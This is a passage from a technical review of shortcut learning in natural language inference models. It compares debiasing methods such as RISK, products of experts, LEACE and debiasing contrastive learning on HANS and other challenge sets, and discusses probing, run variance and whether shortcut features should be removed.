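RISK trains without bias labels, but tuning λ and d on the challenge sets still relies on knowledge of the shortcut. Suppose one value of λ makes a model ignore word overlap and another makes it ignore negation. The first model would score higher on HANS, which tests for reliance on overlap. Choosing λ by that score uses the HANS designers' knowledge of which pairs break the overlap rule, much as a bias label would. Someone with a new dataset and no known shortcut would have no such test to tune on.

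Tuning on in-distribution data would avoid this problem, but it would do little to identify the model that generalizes best. The three versions of RISK are within 0.6 points of each other on MNLI, while their HANS scores differ by up to 6.7 points. On QQP, standard fine-tuning has the highest in-distribution accuracy, so it would be chosen even though it has the lowest accuracy on PAWS. Full RISK has the lowest accuracy on QQP and the highest on PAWS.

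Picking the best of many settings also inflates the reported score. Suppose we try 20 equally good settings, and HANS accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. The average of five runs then has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the best of the 20 averages will be about 1.4 points too high. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the excess is about 3.3. Inflation of this size can't explain RISK's 10-point gain over BERT, but it could easily explain its lead over the closest rival.

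A fairer procedure would tune on one shortcut and test on another. For example, one could choose λ and d on HANS and measure accuracy on pairs where the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer. This would show whether settings that work for a known shortcut also work for one that nobody has identified.

### How much HANS scores vary between runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. Every run had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

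On HANS, accuracy was fairly stable across runs in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, non-entailed hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise but in a different arrangement, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Within that category, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The category makes up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point difference there changes the overall score by about 8 points. Chance alone can therefore make two single runs differ by nearly as much as RISK's gain.

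*BERTs of a feather* attributes this variation to the many solutions that fit MNLI about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that they fall into two groups, one that uses grammar with some success and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so moving gradually from one kind of solution to the other would increase the training loss along the way. An average of five runs can depend heavily on how many fall into each group, so papers should report the individual scores or at least their spread. Neither Wu and Gui nor Gao and colleagues give a spread in their main results.

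Training settings also affect accuracy on HANS. BERT's average score is 61.2% in *Less is Better*, 63.9% in the experiments of Rajaee and colleagues and 52.4% in those of Ravuru and Srivastava. The last two have standard deviations of about 1.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them. A likely reason is the amount of training. Rajaee and colleagues updated the weights about 37,000 times (three passes over MNLI with 32 examples per update), while Ravuru and Srivastava updated them about 1,900 times (five passes with 1,024 examples per update).

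These differences make it risky to compare gains across papers. A product of experts gained 5.1 points on HANS in *Less is Better*, 3.0 in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments and 11.4 in Ravuru and Srivastava's. But the final scores were all between 64% and 67%, so most of the difference in gains comes from the baselines. The baseline is also a problem for Gao and colleagues, who mark only the whitening methods and one similar method as their own runs, and so compare Kernel-Whitening with a BERT that someone else trained.

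### Several methods in one comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava trained models with several methods under the same conditions, with three runs each. UNMASK's rules supplied the bias labels. The strongest method on HANS was a product of experts with group weighting. Its bias-only model takes the rules as yes-or-no features, and training gives more weight to rare combinations of a rule and a label.

The table gives overall accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, with standard deviations between runs.

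| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Product of experts with group weighting | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | No gain | No gain | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 0.3 |
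| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 2.7 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| LEACE | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |

The product of experts with group weighting improved BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The HANS gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but group weighting added only about one point. Scores for parts of HANS are much less certain. On non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words, this method averaged 55.5% with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

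LEACE is the only method in this table that removes directions from the representation. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On HANS, BERT classified more of the non-entailments correctly but many fewer of the entailments. The conflict described in the previous section may explain these losses. The erased features are related to the labels, so removing them also removes information about the task. The effect is clearer in film reviews, where BERT's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when Ravuru and Srivastava erased features the task requires, such as "stupid" and "superb". However, LEACE improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

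Retraining only the last layer gave the best results on CivilComments but didn't improve results on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts in CivilComments mainly concern one label, so a new linear classifier can correct for them, while those in MNLI involve three labels. They didn't test this explanation directly. A method's success on one task doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

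Better accuracy on HANS also doesn't mean better accuracy on new data in general. On SNLI, both products of experts scored about 80%, the same as standard fine-tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava also used their NLI models to sort news articles by topic without further training. The product of experts with group weighting scored 61.1%, compared with 66.8% for standard fine-tuning, but the scores varied so much between runs that this drop could be due to chance.

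The comparison doesn't include RISK or Kernel-Whitening. Running them with the same baseline and seeds, and with settings chosen without HANS, would be much more informative than another comparison with figures from earlier papers.

### Entailments with few shared words

HANS covers only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues examined the whole range of overlap, measured as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for part of the overlap range.

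| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailment, BERT | Non-entailment, BERT | Entailment, RoBERTa | Non-entailment, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong preference for "entailment" appears only at full overlap and mostly disappears with even a small difference in wording. When overlap is very low, BERT prefers "non-entailment", which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse word-overlap bias. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but the sentences have no words in common. Some of the drop in accuracy may instead occur because recognising such an entailment requires more knowledge of the world. But BERT does slightly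 better with no shared words than with a few, so difficulty doesn't simply increase as overlap falls.

They then tested three remedies: training for 20 passes instead of three, a second round of fine-tuning on forgotten examples, and a product of experts with TinyBERT. All three reduced the bias at full overlap, but none helped with low-overlap entailments. At full overlap, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on the entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%.

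A result on WANLI, an NLI dataset that GPT-3 generated and people reviewed, is more encouraging. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on it from 56.9% to 71.6%. This may be a real improvement on new data, but the method also makes BERT answer "non-entailment" more often, which would raise accuracy if most pairs have that label.

Rajaee and colleagues also looked at why the second round of fine-tuning works. The result hardly changed when they removed non-entailments with full overlap, which are counterexamples to the overlap rule, from the set of forgotten examples. At least for this method, examples that contradict a shortcut may matter less than most explanations of debiasing assume.

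Neither Wu and Gui nor Gao and colleagues tested their methods on low-overlap entailments. These would be a good test for RISK in particular, because if its subspace excludes word overlap, accuracy should improve on both high- and low-overlap examples, even though Wu and Gui tuned it only on high-overlap ones.

### Shortcuts in other out-of-distribution data

A test set can come from a different source and still contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked models trained on the SQuAD dataset by their accuracy on five other question-answering datasets, and separately by their reliance on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. They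 measured reliance by how much accuracy fell on SQuAD questions that the shortcut can't solve.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Accuracy on TriviaQA gave a ranking close to the one based on shortcuts, with τ above 0.8. For SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, τ was only 0.25 and 0.09, while for in-distribution accuracy it was 0.70. The rankings cover few models, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst datasets is large.

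Part of the problem is that datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on the shortcuts found in SQuAD. Training on TriviaQA or SearchQA made it about five times as reliant as training on SQuAD did. A model can therefore use a shortcut and still score well on "out-of-distribution" data. However, TriviaQA was one of the worst datasets for training and the best for exposing shortcuts, so whether a dataset shares shortcuts doesn't determine how useful it is as a test.

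HANS avoids this problem for word overlap because it was designed to make that shortcut fail. But such tests exist only for shortcuts that someone has already described. For the unknown shortcuts that RISK is meant to remove, researchers have to rely on general out-of-distribution data, which may not reveal them.

### What better pre-training has fixed

The overlap bias seems to come from fine-tuning, not from BERT's pre-training. Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI pairs into fill-in-the-blank sentences and gave them to BERT before any fine-tuning. BERT did not favor either label at any level of overlap. Training on just a few examples produced a bias towards "entailment", and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented it.

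Better pre-training makes a model less likely to learn the shortcut. RoBERTa, which is about the same size as BERT, scored 74.5% on HANS after standard fine-tuning on MNLI in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments and 73.3% in Rajaee and colleagues', both above the 71.3% that RISK reaches with BERT. Du and colleagues report in their survey that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa consistently generalise better than smaller ones.

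The improvement is uneven. The next table shows accuracy on the three kinds of HANS non-entailments after standard fine-tuning, again from Ravuru and Srivastava.

| The hypothesis consists of | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| The premise's words in a new arrangement | 9.5 | 80.5 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.4 | 30.2 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 5.3 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa mostly avoids the first version of the overlap rule but still often follows the other two. It correctly classified only 17.6% of the full-overlap non-entailments in SNLI, hardly more than BERT. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points lower than BERT's, so better pre-training doesn't help with every shortcut.

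Debiasing has less to fix in a stronger model. The product of experts with group weighting improved BERT by 12.6 points on HANS but RoBERTa by only 4.1. Wu and Gui tested RISK only on BERT, so its benefit for stronger models is unknown.

The evidence on large language models is less direct, because recent studies rarely test them on HANS or PAWS. One exception, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and used HANS to monitor its reliance on overlap, which it treated as a "blindspot". A model that is prompted without such fine-tuning has less opportunity to learn MNLI's shortcuts.

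*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports results for three large models that were not fine-tuned on the tasks. On Adversarial NLI, GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds, Mistral Large 3 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%, compared with 29.4% for RISK. Part of this gap arises because crowd workers wrote the test examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The dataset has also been public since 2019, so the large models' training data may include it. Even so, the gap is far larger than any difference between debiasing methods on this test.

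The same researchers deleted all nouns from the test pairs and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. On MNLI, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on that dataset kept 72%, so it still labelled about 73% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept only 19%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. RoBERTa's high figure is therefore specific to MNLI, as expected if fine-tuning taught it to use MNLI's negations and other remaining cues. But verbs and adjectives can be legitimate evidence for a label, so this test can't separate shortcuts from intended features as cleanly as HANS does.

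## Whether the shortcut leaves the representation, and whether it should

A model can score better on HANS without losing information about word overlap. Its output layer may give overlap less weight, or the model may use overlap only in combination with other features. Accuracy doesn't show whether the information was removed, so researchers use a probe, a small classifier fitted to predict a property from the model's frozen representations.

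### How a probe measures a shortcut

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) uses probes for three shortcuts. The first probe predicts whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the second whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the third whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words, such as "nobody" or "cannot". Each probe is a linear classifier that receives only BERT's [CLS] vector. Half of the pairs in each probing set have the property its probe predicts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

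Accuracy is a crude measure, because a probe with plenty of training data can often pick out even a faint feature. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also compute a compression score. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, and the sender has to transmit which pairs have full overlap. Without a probe, this costs one bit per pair. With a probe, the sender transmits the first 2% of the answers at one bit each, and both sides train the probe on them. The probe then predicts the next block of answers. Each answer costs −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gave it, so an answer costs 0.15 bits at q = 0.9 and a full bit at q = 0.5. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks. The score is

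C = (bits without a probe) / (bits with the probe).

A score C of 1 means that the vectors don't help. The first 2% of the labels are never compressed, so C can't exceed 50. A probe must be accurate after only a few examples to get a high score, so C measures how easily a linear classifier can find the feature.

### More robust models with more accessible shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI in the standard way and with eight debiasing setups, each using a bias-only or weak model. The table shows some of their results for word overlap, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the HANS non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words.

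| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS non-entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pre-trained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularisation with a small-sample BERT | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, trained together with TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

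Standard fine-tuning makes overlap easier for a probe to find, and debiasing makes it easier still. All eight debiased models had a higher compression score than the standard one. In the last row, the probe needs about 0.20 bits per answer instead of 0.31, although the model classifies nearly twice as many HANS pairs correctly.

The trend also appears within a single method, debiased focal loss, where raising the exponent γ (usually 2) strengthens the debiasing. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract.

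The relationship between robustness and extractability is less certain among debiased models. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, Mendelson and Belinkov computed seven correlations between a model's compression score and its improvement on challenging data. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. But each is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level.

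The exception is negation on MNLI, with a correlation of −0.26. All the debiased models still had higher compression than standard fine-tuning, between 2.60 and 2.85 compared with 2.42, but their accuracy on a hard subset of MNLI hardly changed, so there was little change in robustness for compression to correlate with. On SNLI, two debiased models did better on HANS than the standard model even though overlap was harder to extract from them. Debiasing with a weak model therefore usually, but not always, makes a shortcut easier to extract.

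A probe for a shortcut feature may partly be detecting the label. By McCoy and colleagues' count, the premise entails the hypothesis in 89% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs, compared with about a third of all pairs. A representation that encoded only whether a pair is an entailment would therefore let a probe identify full overlap with about 78% accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this by splitting the probing sets by label, and reported the same trends.

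Debiased models could also have richer representations in general. To check, Mendelson and Belinkov probed for nine linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject. The debiased models scored only slightly higher than the standard model, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

### Why debiasing can require the shortcut

The training losses offer a possible explanation. Suppose there are two labels, and a pair's meaning makes "entailment" 99% likely whatever its overlap. The product of experts fits the data best when the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the bias-only model's. If the bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 because of high overlap, the main model should give it 0.92. If the bias-only model gives it 0.3 because of low overlap, the main model should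 give it 0.996. The main model needs information about the overlap to treat these two pairs differently.

The debiased focal loss gives the same two figures when γ is 1. When γ is 2, they become 0.55 and 0.998, so the main model has to take even more account of overlap. This fits the rise in compression with γ. These methods reduce the model's preference for the answer that the shortcut suggests, but they can do so by teaching it to correct for the shortcut rather than ignore it.

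### Debiasing contrastive learning

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, tried to improve robustness and make shortcuts harder to extract at the same time. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), moves the representations of some examples closer together and others further apart. For each training example, called the anchor, it chooses both groups so that shortcuts can't explain the result:

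1. A TinyBERT trained on the task serves as the weak model. Training examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6 form a "debiasing set".
2. The positives, which should move closer to the anchor, are the 150 examples in the debiasing set that have the anchor's label but are least similar to it.
3. The main negative, which should move away, is the example with a different label that TinyBERT represents most similarly to the anchor. DCT chooses it again in each pass over the data, using a snapshot of TinyBERT from the same stage of training.
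4. A queue of stored representations supplies further negatives. A slowly changing copy of the main model computes them, which keeps old and new entries comparable.

Suppose the anchor pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". A suitable positive would be an entailment with no shared words, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside". A suitable negative would pair the anchor's premise with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Word overlap doesn't help bring the anchor closer to this positive or separate it from this negative.

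For an anchor i and a positive j, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ],

where k runs over the negatives and τ = 0.04 makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. DCT averages this over the positives and adds it to the usual cross-entropy loss, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

The next table gives compression scores for three shortcuts in MNLI, followed by accuracy in percent.

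| Method | Overlap | Unbroken stretch | Negation | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

The middle three rows, which come from separately trained models, largely confirm Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that debiasing makes shortcuts more accessible. DCT makes all three shortcuts less accessible, and Lyu and colleagues found the same on SNLI and FEVER. A model can therefore become more robust without its shortcuts becoming more accessible.

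DCT doesn't remove the shortcuts, though. A probe can still identify full overlap from its representations with 85% accuracy, compared with 89% after standard fine-tuning. Its compression score of 2.79 is also well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured before any fine-tuning.

DCT's advantage on HANS also depends on the threshold of 0.6. At the other four thresholds that Lyu and colleagues tried, accuracy was between 64.9% and 67.1%, slightly below the product of experts. They report the threshold that scored best on HANS itself, so the comparison favours DCT. The lower probe scores are the more distinctive result, but they didn't probe the versions of DCT without its special sampling, so ordinary contrastive learning might account for some of the reduction.

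### The missing probe of RISK

*Less is Better* argues that RISK removes shortcuts from the representation, but Wu and Gui evaluate RISK only by its accuracy. Nobody else seems to have published a probe of it, so there is no direct evidence that its subspace leaves out word overlap or negation.

Such a probe would have to test both BERT's vector z and the short code ẑ that RISK's classifier receives, because BERT could still encode overlap in z while the Recovery Layer filters it out. A low score for ẑ wouldn't be enough, because any 16-number code probably holds less information than a 768-number vector. A fair comparison would be with 16 numbers that PCA extracts from a BERT with standard fine-tuning. The probe should also use pairs that all have the same label, so that it can't rely on the link between overlap and entailment.

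### Irrelevant and necessary features

A low probe score is only desirable if the task doesn't require the feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) illustrates this with two examples. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" remains positive if we replace the director's name. The second example pairs the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the contradictory hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If we blank out "not", we can no longer determine the label.

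They describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when we replace a feature, given that the feature is present and the example has the label in question.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces that label, given that the feature is absent and the example has a different label.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over the contexts in which the feature might occur. The director's name is low on both, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for "contradiction" but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a low probability of sufficiency spurious, so "not" counts as spurious even though a perfect reader would rely on it.

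To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the first two could easily be off by 0.2, but they are clearly higher than the estimate for punctuation.

Word overlap is a less convincing example of a necessary feature than negation is. If we change "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor", the overlap falls and the entailment disappears, but the sentence also makes a different claim. "Someone gave a physician money" follows from the original premise despite sharing no words with it, so entailment doesn't require overlap. A model needs to compare the content of the two sentences, and shared words are often part of that comparison.

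Some of the rules that UNMASK lists as shortcuts look even more like legitimate evidence. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI sample, only 53% of examples with a negation word in the hypothesis were labeled "contradiction". The figure was 83% when the premise contained a word such as "always" and the hypothesis contained a word such as "never". This combination is close to what a careful reader would look for, so a method that removed every feature on the list would also remove information relevant to the task.

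### What HANS measures besides overlap

Necessary features are also harder to test. We can test an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same, but for a necessary one we have to keep the feature and change its context, which introduces other difficulties. For example, HANS keeps overlap complete but requires a model to understand passives and sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MNLI.

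Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

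For RoBERTa-large, the gap between entailments and non-entailments is 44 points on HANS but less than 4 on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the low HANS scores.

The two sets also differ in how much their sentence pairs overlap. The MNLI subset includes pairs just short of full overlap, where Rajaee and colleagues found that the preference for "entailment" mostly disappears. Even the MNLI exceptions with full overlap often contain a negation, which gives the model another clue. The 93.6% therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa-large has stopped using the overlap rule, but a low HANS score isn't a pure measure of reliance on that rule either.

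### Erasing each kind of feature

Joshi and colleagues compared overlap and negation with an irrelevant feature they planted. They made 25% of MNLI hypotheses end in "!!", and 90% of those pairs had the label "neutral". They then asked what happens when a model can no longer use each feature.

For the erasure test, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data balanced so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They then removed the feature from the final representation with iterative nullspace projection and trained a new classifier on what remained. Removing most of the overlap information took about 300 rounds. By then, accuracy had fallen sharply on non-entailments with high overlap, the examples they were most concerned about, but less on average. Removing "!!" made no significant difference. Negation was in between, with accuracy holding up for longer than with overlap before dropping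 suddenly.

He and colleagues proved that erasing a feature related to the label necessarily removes some information about the label. In this balanced data, the feature and the label were independent, so the loss must have another cause. Joshi and colleagues suggest that overlap and negation form composite features with other words, such as "not good", and that erasing overlap or negation also destroys these composites. But 300 rounds remove about 300 of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions, so some of the damage may come from removing so many dimensions. Erasing the same number of random directions would show how much.

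*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to remove a single direction for negation from BERT. On an inference task where negation matters, erasing it at layer 6 reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved the results on average. Whether a direction helps can therefore depend on the layer. Accuracy was only 59% before erasure, so these results are weak evidence of what the task needs.

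Removal works well when a feature is irrelevant to the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies LEACE to document vectors used for search. In matching summaries of the same Swiss court case across languages, erasing language from the vectors improved every result except one that was already perfect. The language of a summary doesn't affect which case it describes, so there was no composite feature to lose.

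### Necessity and the probe results

Joshi and colleagues use necessity to explain why debiased models still encode shortcuts. They first show the effect on artificial sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two integers are identical, and the presence of the number 2 is an irrelevant shortcut. In the other, the label is 1 if either the first two integers are identical or the number 2 is present, but not both. The 2 is necessary in this second task because removing it flips the label.

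In both tasks, the researchers varied how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label. In the first task, the 2 became harder to extract as the correlation weakened. In the second, it remained easy to extract even when the correlation was zero. So a model can need a feature to find the answer even when that feature is useless as a shortcut.

On MNLI, they probed RoBERTa-large after several kinds of training, including subsampling and group DRO. Subsampling balances the labels among examples with and without the feature. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever combination of feature and label currently has the highest loss. The table gives compression scores.

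| Training method | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

As Joshi and colleagues expected, none of the methods made overlap or negation harder to extract. Subsampling and group DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, but the product of experts and the debiased focal loss left it almost as accessible as before. The task doesn't require "!!", so Joshi and colleagues' appeal to necessity can't explain why those two methods left it accessible. Both use a bias-only model, so the main model may retain the feature to correct for it. Necessary features and the form of the training loss probably both contribute to Mendelson and Belinkov's finding.

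### Whether shortcuts are redundant

Wu and Gui's premise that shortcuts are redundant holds for a director's name or a planted "!!", which a model can lose without harm, but not for negation. Their definition makes negation redundant because some examples lack it, but a model that can't detect "not" will misread every sentence that contains it.

The best defence of RISK is that its subspace may keep how a word combines with its context and drop only the word's presence. Let n be −1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and +1 if it doesn't. Let m be +1 if the premise supports the hypothesis with any negation removed, and −1 if the premise rules it out. The pair is an entailment if nm is +1 and a contradiction if nm is −1.

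| Negation in the hypothesis | Premise and remaining content | (n, m, nm) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Agree | (1, 1, 1) | Entailment |
| Yes | Agree | (−1, 1, −1) | Contradiction |
| No | Conflict | (1, −1, −1) | Contradiction |
| Yes | Conflict | (−1, −1, 1) | Entailment |

If the representation has a separate coordinate for each of the three quantities, we can delete n and still classify every pair correctly from nm. The product is also informative and exists for every pair, with or without a negation, so it meets Wu and Gui's definition of an intended feature. On this reading, RISK would discard the feature "the hypothesis contains a negation" and keep the feature "the negation reverses what the premise supports".

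For this to work, the model must have computed the product before the projection. If the representation contained only n and m, deleting n would make the task impossible. RISK projects after BERT's twelve layers, so BERT could already have combined the two. The subspace must also include the product's direction and exclude n's. The label loss favours the product, but a subspace with spare dimensions can keep both. In MNLI, contradictions also contain negations about three times as often as other pairs, so even the product alone would carry some information about n.

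RISK keeps its accuracy on MNLI, as this defence predicts, but it would also keep it if the subspace still contained the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues' erasure results are some evidence against the defence in the case of overlap, because they also edited the final representation and the model still lost accuracy. Their negation result is more favourable. One could test RISK directly on sentence pairs whose correct label reverses when "not" is added or removed. A model that had lost information about negation would give both versions the same answer, and a model that relied on the shortcut would answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appeared.

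Work on social bias gives the defence some indirect support. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports interventions on a language model's internal features that reduced gender and race bias by 6% to 34% while the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. The interventions therefore partly separated the model's use of a feature from its ability to recognise it. But the same type of intervention increased bias related to education by 75.5%, so the separation isn't reliable.

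### Limiting a shortcut instead of deleting it

Another option is to isolate the shortcut and limit its influence. *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compresses BERT's vector to 64 numbers, much like RISK, but reserves four of them for "literal" information and 60 for meaning. The four are trained to predict the share of words the two sentences have in common. A separate network is trained to predict these four from the other 60, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The classifier then makes one prediction from each part, and the literal one counts 15% as much as the other.

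This model scored 71.1% on HANS and 84.2% on MNLI, about the same as RISK. Gao and colleagues describe the method as requiring no prior knowledge, but its training uses a measure of word overlap. They also tried a β-VAE, a kind of autoencoder that separates features without labels for them. It reached only 65.6% on HANS, close to the 64.6% of RISK without its projection loss. They conclude that, without some prior knowledge, an autoencoder can't ensure that its representation generalises, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' identifiability result.

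Gao and colleagues didn't probe the 60 numbers for overlap either, so we don't know how well the separation works. Still, the design requires less than deletion does, because the classifier can take overlap into account if it turns out to be useful for some pairs.

### Moving from one shortcut to another

Probes show what a representation contains, but a model may not use everything in it. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore looked at models' predictions. They built six datasets in which they controlled every shortcut. Three use pairs of number sequences, with tasks such as deciding which sequence starts with the greater number. The other three use English sentences and test knowledge of synonyms, logic or common sense.

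Each dataset contains two planted shortcuts, one targeted and one hidden. The debiasing methods had information only about the targeted one. In the synonym task, the correct label depends on whether a word in one sentence means the same as its counterpart in the other. For example, "sickness" in "What the group hate most is the sickness" may be paired with "illness". The targeted shortcut changes "hate" to "like" or "love", depending on the label. The hidden shortcut adds an opening such as "What we think", which matches across the two sentences only when the label is "entailment".

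Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut as the share of predictions that agree with it when it is unrelated to the correct answer. A model that doesn't use the shortcut should score about 50%. Debiasing usually brought reliance on the targeted shortcut close to 50%. The table shows what happened to reliance on the hidden shortcut, followed by accuracy on test data without either shortcut.

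| Task | Hidden shortcut, standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, best debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Sums of numbers | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
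| Logic | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Common sense | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 50.2% | 51.1% |

Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in 15 of the 18 combinations, and all three exceptions involve confidence regularisation. Reweighting and the product of experts made the models rely almost completely on it in three of the tasks. Their losses encourage this because they leave the model to find whatever else predicts the label, and the model will use the hidden shortcut if it is easier to learn than the task. A test for the targeted shortcut alone would miss this and show a clear success.

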